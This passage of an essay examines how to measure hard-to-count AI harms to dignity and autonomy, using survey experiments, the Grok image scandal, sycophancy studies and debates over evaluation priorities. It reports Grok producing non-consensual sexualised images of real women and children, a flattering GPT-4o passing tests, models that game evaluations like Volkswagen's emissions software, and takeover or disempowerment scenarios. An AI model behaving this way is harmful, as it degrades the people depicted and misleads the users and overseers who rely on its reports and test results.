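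Participants then rated how dehumanising the decision was, for example whether the decision maker treated them like an object. They also rated how respectfully the decision maker treated them, on a four-question scale that explicitly mentioned dignity. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Dehumanisation: human | Dehumanisation: AI | Respectful treatment: human | Respectful treatment: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
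| Diagnosis made | 2.50 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| No diagnosis | 2.78 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.01 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

People found the AI more dehumanising in every case. They even found an AI that gave them a kidney or ventilator more dehumanising than a person who refused them one (3.31 against 3.01). The difference between human and AI on respectful treatment was statistically significant only for diagnosis.

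The two scales therefore don't measure quite the same thing. When a kidney or ventilator was at stake, ratings of respectful treatment depended mostly on whether the patient got it. One participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result." A hospital could raise its score on that scale by approving more requests, without treating patients any more respectfully. The dehumanisation score for AI hardly changed with the outcome, so it may better indicate how people feel about the way they were treated.

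The participants only imagined these decisions and weren't told how accurate the app was. Attitudes may also have changed now that more than a billion people use AI. The experiment still shows that researchers can detect differences in perceived dignity with a few short questions.

### A dignity scale that already exists

Doctors who care for dying patients have been measuring dignity for much longer. *The Patient Dignity Inventory* (Chochinov, Hassard and colleagues, 2008) describes a 25-item questionnaire based on earlier research into how terminally ill patients understood dignity. The items include "feeling a burden to others", loss of privacy and not feeling valued. Patients rate each item from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem).

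Chochinov and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 253 patients in Canada and Australia. Patients' scores on two occasions correlated at 0.85, so the results were fairly stable. The scores also rose and fell with other measures of distress, as they should if the questionnaire works. The items fell into five groups: symptoms, existential distress, dependency, peace of mind and social support. Together, these accounted for 58% of the variation in answers.

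The team also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. This statistic shows how closely the answers to different items go together. In its standardised form, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. With 25 items, an average correlation of only about 0.35 is enough to give 0.93. The result shows that the total score is consistent, but not that the items all measure one thing.

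The inventory shows that researchers can build a usable scale for something as abstract as dignity, but they couldn't necessarily give the same questions to chatbot users. Items about bodily functions and physical symptoms would make little sense. The distress the inventory measures also usually comes from illness, whereas an AI dignity harm comes from how a system or its user treats someone. A few items might still be useful, such as those on privacy, respect and control over one's life.

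Even within medicine, the Patient Dignity Inventory needs checking each time it is used with a new group. *Validity and reliability of the Brazilian version of the Patient Dignity Inventory* (Donato, Chiba and colleagues, 2021) found that the items fell into three groups instead of five and explained 40.9% of the variation. *Distinct trajectories of PDI-measured dignity-related distress and associated factors Among ICU survivors* (2026) cautions that earlier use with critically ill patients does not fully establish the scale's validity for people who have left intensive care. Adapting the scale from hospital care to image generators would be a much larger change, so AI researchers would do better to copy the method, starting with interviews and testing the resulting questions, than to copy the questionnaire.

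### Counting Grok's images

In early 2026, researchers and journalists counted one kind of dignity harm within weeks. Starting in late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real women and children, often by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (*The New York Times*) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

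The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes a third analysis.

| Source | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
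|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women | No total given |

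These results differ less than they appear to. AI Forensics' figures imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also covers men and children. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

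The Center's main estimate has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center's analysis was AI-assisted, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so there may also be classification errors.

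The count was possible because Grok posted the images from a single public account, an analytics company had collected the posts, and the pictures showed whether they met the criteria. None of this applied to Grok's app and website, where people could make sexual images privately. Outsiders can't always get access to public posts either. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into the wider problem of such images.

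Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by the time the estimates came out. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, if it finds that X broke the law (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later said it would stop Grok's X account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

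In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it published a further update on its Grok investigation.

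The number of images is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a website that at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. If that ratio held for the newspaper's 1.8 million images, they would show roughly 160,000 women. The real number could be much higher or lower, because some targets were celebrities who may have appeared thousands of times, while others were ordinary users of X.

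The totals also leave out consent, which is central to the wrong. An image of a fictional woman in a bikini would meet the visual criteria, and so would a picture a user requested of herself. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who found a sexualised picture of herself and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission", but her image counts the same as one made with permission. The totals don't show who saw the pictures, how long they stayed online or what happened to the women afterwards.

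Some of the worst insults to dignity are hard to see in total counts. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis. Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. Each is one image in a count of millions. Researchers could record such cases by coding a smaller sample in more detail, noting whether the person shown is real, who requested the image, and what it expresses about the person shown.

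### When raters disagree

Counting dignity harms requires people, or models that imitate people, to judge what is demeaning. Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as error and settle it by majority vote, which can erase the information they need.

Suppose 100 people rate a joke about a minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. Of those 20, 14 find the joke demeaning, compared with 8 of the other 80. Only 22 of the 100 raters object, so the majority label is "not demeaning", even though 70% of the minority raters disagree. Reporting the two groups' ratings separately would show this disagreement.

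Some disagreement is uninformative because it comes from carelessness or unclear instructions. Formosa and colleagues removed 265 of their original 743 participants for failing attention checks, so carelessness can be common. FairPrism's raters often disagreed about the sentence "Keep your daughters locked up!", and Corvi and colleagues trace this to definitions written for descriptions, which don't clearly cover commands. A better definition could resolve that disagreement.

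Researchers can try to separate these causes. If they ask the same people again a week later, careless answers will tend to change more than sincere ones. If they clarify the instructions and the disagreement shrinks, the wording was probably at fault. Remaining differences that vary with people's background or experience are more likely to reflect different views of what the sentence expresses.

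Corvi and colleagues mostly want to reduce disagreement among raters. FairPrism's raters, for example, agreed that one joke containing an anti-gay slur was harmful but not on how harmful it was. Corvi and colleagues recommend asking raters only which patterns are present. This makes labels more consistent but discards information about severity, which most safety benchmarks already lack.

The views of the targeted group are strong evidence, but they can't settle every case. Members of a group often disagree, for instance about whether reclaiming a slur is acceptable. People can also sincerely feel humiliated when others are only asking for equal treatment, as some white Southerners did under desegregation. Publishing the ratings by group, with raters' reasons, lets readers judge such cases for themselves.

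### Who writes the definitions?

Raters can only answer the questions they are given, so it also matters who writes the categories. Corvi and colleagues built their categories from academic theory and acknowledge that their backgrounds probably leave gaps in them. Chien and Danks recommend involving members of affected communities from the start, because changes in how people see themselves are harder for outsiders to notice than a lost job or a refused loan.

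Asking people to describe what affects their dignity can reveal things that a fixed list misses. In a Dutch study, *Analysis of the construct of dignity and content validity*, Albers, Pasman and colleagues (2011) surveyed nearly 5,000 people who had written down their wishes for end-of-life care. Half rated the items in an early version of the Patient Dignity Inventory, and the other half described in their own words what would affect their dignity. Most of the items came up in these answers, but people also mentioned being able to communicate and the quality of their care, which the inventory did not cover.

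The answers also differed by group. Among members of an organisation that supports the right to die, 73% thought losing control of their bodily functions would affect their dignity a lot. Among people who had signed a statement refusing euthanasia, nearly all of them religious, the figure was 41%. The second group was slightly more concerned about not being treated with respect or understanding (57% against 52%). A team that consulted only one group would have got a different idea of what matters most depending on which group it chose.

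Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that general harm taxonomies need similar work before people can use them in a particular sector. They call this work "vernacularization", a term borrowed from anthropologists who study how communities adapt human rights to local life. When they applied it to education, they found that some harms become considerably more serious there. Harm to dignity might be one of these. A student may not mind a sarcastic comment on an essay from a chatbot they use for fun, but feel humiliated by the same comment from one that the school uses to mark work in front of the class.

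Consultation requires someone to decide who counts as affected, which Chien and Danks point out is already a value judgement. A company could invite only people who are likely to agree with it. Taking part can also be a burden, especially for people who have to describe abuse they have suffered. Paying participants and publishing their objections, including the ones the company rejected, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

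### Felt dignity and violated dignity

One objection to these methods is that they measure two different things. Questionnaires record whether people feel they have lost dignity, while coding schemes and consent rules record whether someone has violated it. Albers and colleagues similarly distinguish personal dignity, a sense of worth that circumstances can raise or lower, from basic dignity, which every human being has and nothing can take away. The Patient Dignity Inventory measures only personal dignity.

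As Hellman's examples showed, the two can come apart in both directions:

| | The person feels a loss of dignity | The person feels no loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone violated their dignity** | A woman finds a sexualised image of herself on X | A woman never learns that such an image of her exists |
| **Nobody violated their dignity** | A patient with kind and careful nurses is ashamed of being incontinent | A patient is comfortable with the same care |

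A single dignity score would be misleading and easy to manipulate. If a regulator counted only distress, a platform could improve its figures by making it harder for people to find out about images of themselves. Counting only violations would not show the regulator which of the people affected needed help.

Researchers therefore also can't validate one measure just by checking that it agrees with the other. Chochinov and colleagues could compare their inventory with other measures of distress because they wanted to measure distress. A scheme for coding demeaning images might be sound even if its results were only weakly related to how upset people were. Its users would need other evidence, for instance that it treats similar cases alike and that people from different groups accept the reasoning behind it.

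Researchers can measure violations and distress separately and report a result for each. For the Grok images, they could take a random sample, count the ones that show real people who had not consented, and estimate the total number of violations from that count. To learn about distress, they would need to ask the people in the pictures. But some of those people would not know that the pictures existed, and the researchers would have to decide whether to tell them.

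## Is alignment evaluation neglecting harms that are hard to count?

Alignment evaluation is the testing of AI systems to see whether they behave as people intend. Critics who accuse it of neglecting dignity, autonomy and judgement rely on an argument with two premises:

- Evaluators put more effort into harms that they can measure easily.
- The ease of measuring a harm is a poor guide to its importance.

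If both are true, some important harms will get less attention than their importance suggests. Working on an important harm can still be a poor use of a researcher's time if nobody knows how to make progress on it, so the gap in attention doesn't by itself show neglect. Poor measurement makes progress harder, because a team that can't tell whether a change helped will struggle to improve anything. Critics therefore also need to show that more work would achieve something, and the trials and coding schemes described in earlier sections suggest that it would.

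### Does effort follow measurability?

People give extra weight to numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. Half of them saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, and the other half saw the reverse. The expensive hotel got 51.6% of the choices when the ratings were numbers and 33.0% when the prices were. People also favored the numbered feature when they hired candidates for real money or gave to charity. They do so because numbers are easier to compare, and a follow-up on restaurants found no sign that they thought the numbered feature was more important.

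If AI developers react the same way, a hacking score will count for more in a release meeting than a tester's written concern, even if everyone there cares equally about both. But the experiments tested how people choose between options, not how they decide what to study.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). Of all 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

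Part of that last contrast comes from the definitions. The study assigned each paper to only one class and defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most papers about such harms would have counted as ethics. The 94% figure is better evidence, because the study's definition of safety doesn't require automated metrics.

*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) compares how harms arise with what safety evaluations cover. In an earlier analysis of incidents, 69% of harms arose when people interacted with AI, but fewer than 10% of safety evaluations covered such interaction. This fits the gap that Rismani and colleagues found between where researchers measure and where harm occurs.

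Catastrophic risks are the best counterexample to the claim that harms that are hard to count get neglected. There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, yet companies have written their most detailed policies about them. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She found no rigorous justification for these figures. She also pointed out that the definition left out models that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. Evidently, companies will act on a risk they measure badly if they think the stakes are high enough.

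Even so, companies usually test for these risks by measuring a capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer, which gives a fairly clear result. OpenAI made such measurability a condition for tracking a risk. Effort therefore depends on both the stakes and whether a usable indicator exists.

The same preference can affect research on autonomy. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of how much power a person loses to an AI adviser. In simplified form, it is

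disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

The index measures both terms against the person's original goals. The paper leaves for future work the case in which the adviser changes those goals, as might have happened to the girl who stopped wanting to play soccer. That case is harder to formalise and is the one that troubles philosophers most.

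Measurability is a poor guide to importance, even though some of the worst harms, such as deaths, are also among the easiest to count. GDP leaves out most unpaid housework, but that doesn't mean housework has no value. Still, critics who say evaluations neglect hard-to-count harms can't infer that a harm is large from the fact that nobody has measured it. Without data, we can't tell whether loss of judgement is severe in a few chatbot users, mild in many, or rare.

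### Should catastrophic risks come first?

Many safety researchers could accept all this and still defend their priorities. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The arithmetic supports him. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. Some catastrophes are also irreversible. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it spreads, so a small safety team has good reason to concentrate on mistakes it can't undo.

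This is a reason to spend more on catastrophic risks, but not to ignore other harms. A company will probably learn less from its tenth test of whether a model helps with biological weapons than from its first study of whether users lose skills.

Other researchers argue that slow harms can lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. In decisive risk, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or cripples civilisation. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

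In her example, set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power to three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer know what to believe turn on one another, and governments fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with more trust and more stable markets might have recovered from the same blackout.

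*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a triggering event or any AI system disobeying them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some states that live on oil revenue. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the process harder to stop.

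At first, people might be richer and safer than before, so the usual statistics, such as economic growth and crime rates, would look good even as people lost influence over the decisions that shape their lives. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually become unable to secure even basic necessities.

Other work on catastrophic risk has begun to include such paths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives gradual loss of control its own category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes cases in which people survive, and may even prosper, but permanently lose their influence. If these paths are plausible, even a team that cares only about existential catastrophe has a reason to track human autonomy and judgement.

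The accounts of societal disaster by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues are so far only scenarios. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to reinterpret what is happening, organise and resist, and thinks major social conflict could begin before the most advanced systems arrive.

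This makes a smooth decline less likely. But people can resist only what they notice, and they can easily miss lost skills and adaptive preferences. Good measurements could help produce the opposition Jedlička expects.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that AI creates. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation to measure whether people can still understand the law, though this indicator needs care because laws were often hard to understand long before AI. Kasirzadeh also calls for monitoring, but concedes that gradual, interacting risks are harder to model mathematically than a single event.

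These scenarios give evaluators much less reason to measure harms to dignity. A demeaning picture of one woman wrongs her even if it doesn't affect the stability of society. If evaluators studied slow harms only because they might lead to catastrophe, they could still leave out most dignity harms.

### Do researchers study these harms under other names?

Critics may also overlook existing research on these harms because they search for the wrong words. An audit that looks for "autonomy" can miss work on sycophancy, emotional reliance, persuasion or user interface design. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations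 users had rated, the share with the potential to disempower people had risen over time, though they couldn't say why.

However, a harm's name affects what researchers look for. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. In the earlier example, the outlines the student requests for every essay could pass all four checks.

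Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate groups study social, catastrophic and existential risks with their own terms and methods, and risks build up in the gaps between them. Research in one group may not affect decisions in another. For example, a psychologist may publish a good study of dependence when no AI company has agreed to delay a model because of the result.

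### When a measure becomes a target

A more basic objection is that a bad measure may be worse than none. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that once people know how they are being assessed, they start working towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Schools do this when they teach to the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. With AI, this can happen without any engineer intending it, because training can adapt a model to whatever its developers reward.

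Suppose a regulator judged companion chatbots by the average time users spent on them. A company could reduce that time while making users more dependent, by shortening replies and sending more reminders to come back. It could then cite its official score in response to complaints. Without the score, the regulator would at least be aware that it didn't know how dependent users were.

But an inaccurate measure can be better than none. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a chatbot, and their real effects on users' independence are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher is better. A test measures this effect with random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The version with the highest score will score about 3.5 on average, roughly twice its average real effect of 1.8. Choosing that version is still far better than choosing at random,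 which would give an average effect of 0. A perfect test would raise the average to only about 2.5.

Random error therefore makes a test less useful but not harmful. A measure does harm when better scores go with worse effects, as happened with users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o, or when people see a good score and stop looking for other evidence. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them.

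Leaving one harm without a number also biases decisions when everything else has one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how good test results outweighed testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, as we would expect from the hotel experiment.

Developers can make an evaluation harder to game by using several measures at once. For dependence, they might combine a questionnaire, a test of people's skills without AI, and a trial in which people take a break from the chatbot. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* also proposes that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to measure.

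### Two models and a missing column

An invented example shows what happens when a decision leaves out an unmeasured harm. A company can release model A or model B. A causes 10 units of harm that the company measures and 8 units that it doesn't. B causes 12 and 3. If *w* is the weight that the company gives to each unit of unmeasured harm, the totals are

A = 10 + 8*w*

B = 12 + 3*w*

| Weight on unmeasured harm | Total for A | Total for B | Less harmful model |
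|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | A |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | A |
| 0.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | Equal |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | B |

B is less harmful whenever the weight is above 0.4. A company that looks only at measured harm will choose A, as if it had set the weight at zero. A rough guess is usually more plausible than zero, even if the company left the other harm out because it had no reliable figure.

The company doesn't need to know the numbers 8 and 3 precisely. Suppose its best evidence puts A's unmeasured harm between 6 and 10, and B's between 1 and 3. A's unmeasured harm is then at least 3 units greater than B's. If the company weights both kinds of harm equally, this outweighs A's advantage of 2 on measured harm, so B is the better choice anywhere within those ranges. If the ranges overlapped, the company would need better evidence or a different way to decide.

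The example makes a strong assumption that both kinds of harm fit on a common scale. The weight of 0.4 depends on the units. If the company recorded the unmeasured harms as 80 and 30, the models would tie at a weight of 0.04, although nothing about the models had changed. The weight also combines a unit conversion with a moral judgement, such as how much humiliation matters compared with injury. Adding the columns also assumes that less of one harm can make up for more of the other, which someone with Kantian views would reject.

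*On the limits of evaluation* (Berman and Cooper, 2024) discusses assumptions of this kind, including that evaluators should judge a system by its consequences and can do so without considering its context. Someone who rejects the common scale can still say that a model is better if it does less harm of both kinds, but that rule doesn't help here because each model does less of one kind and more of the other.

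### What measuring costs

Even a rough estimate may require information about people's private lives. To look for dependence, a company has to search conversations about marriages, illnesses and debts. It can have a language model read them and report only totals to researchers, but users may still hold back if they know their conversations are being searched. Kasirzadeh cites research in which people changed their behaviour because they thought someone might be watching. Holding back would be a real loss for someone with nobody else to talk to.

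How many conversations a company needs to analyze depends on how precise its estimate has to be. Suppose that 760 in every million conversations show a serious problem, the rate that Sharma and colleagues reported for severe potential for reality distortion, and that the classifier makes no mistakes. The company would need about 500,000 conversations to estimate this rate to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, but only about 20,000 to estimate it to within 50%. A company that first works out how much precision its decision requires can often leave most conversations unread. It could also ask for volunteers, though people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

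### Judging without counting

Some decisions don't need a total. The EU's new ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent applies no matter how few people a system affects. A developer could similarly reject any model that exceeds a set limit before comparing scores. If the limit on unmeasured harm in the example were 5 units, model A would fail regardless of the weight.

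Few leading developers have such a line for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Nvidia's wording still depends on scale, which suggests that counting is hard to avoid altogether. A ban also gives no guidance about harms just below the line, and it works badly when the same behaviour helps one user and harms another, as advice often does.

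Harms that are hard to count are better assessed by reviewing individual cases in depth. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask which people the system hurts, what evidence would show that it has failed, and who is entitled to bring a complaint. For a companion chatbot, a panel could read 50 long conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and write down its concerns before seeing any test scores so that it doesn't defer to them. Fifty cases can't show how common a problem is, and a company that picks the cases can hide the worst ones. The panel would also need the authority to delay a release, which the testers of GPT-4o evidently lacked.

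People affected by AI can also report harms that experts haven't thought of. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit posts about AI without starting from an existing list. Each category has a description of what triggers the harm, how it affects users and how it differs from neighbouring categories. Building categories from what people describe could help with harms that have no name yet. But Reddit posters aren't typical of all AI users, and people who don't realise they have lost something won't write about it.

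Berman, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024) that AI's effects on society depend on the setting, that some effects have no common scale, and that whoever chooses which effects to examine exercises power. Their example is a language model that performs worse in Indigenous languages. A fairness test would encourage the developer to collect more data in those languages, but some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, than about wider access to language technology. The test would measure the performance gap without showing whether the community wants the developer to close it.

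Berman and colleagues therefore propose starting with governance. Affected communities would first get a real say in overseeing a system and holding its developer to account, then use taxonomies and tests to inform their decisions. In the two-model example, this would mean agreeing on who sets the weight before calculating a total.

They leave others to work out the practical arrangements, which is difficult. A school or a Māori language organisation already has ways to make decisions, but the users of a global chatbot are mostly strangers who talk to it in private. A community also can't object to a harm that nobody has detected, so it will still need some measurements. Some hazards hardly depend on the setting. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous everywhere, and a developer has to test for them before release. Starting with governance makes more sense when a school is choosing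 an AI tutor than when a company is deciding whether its model is too dangerous to release.
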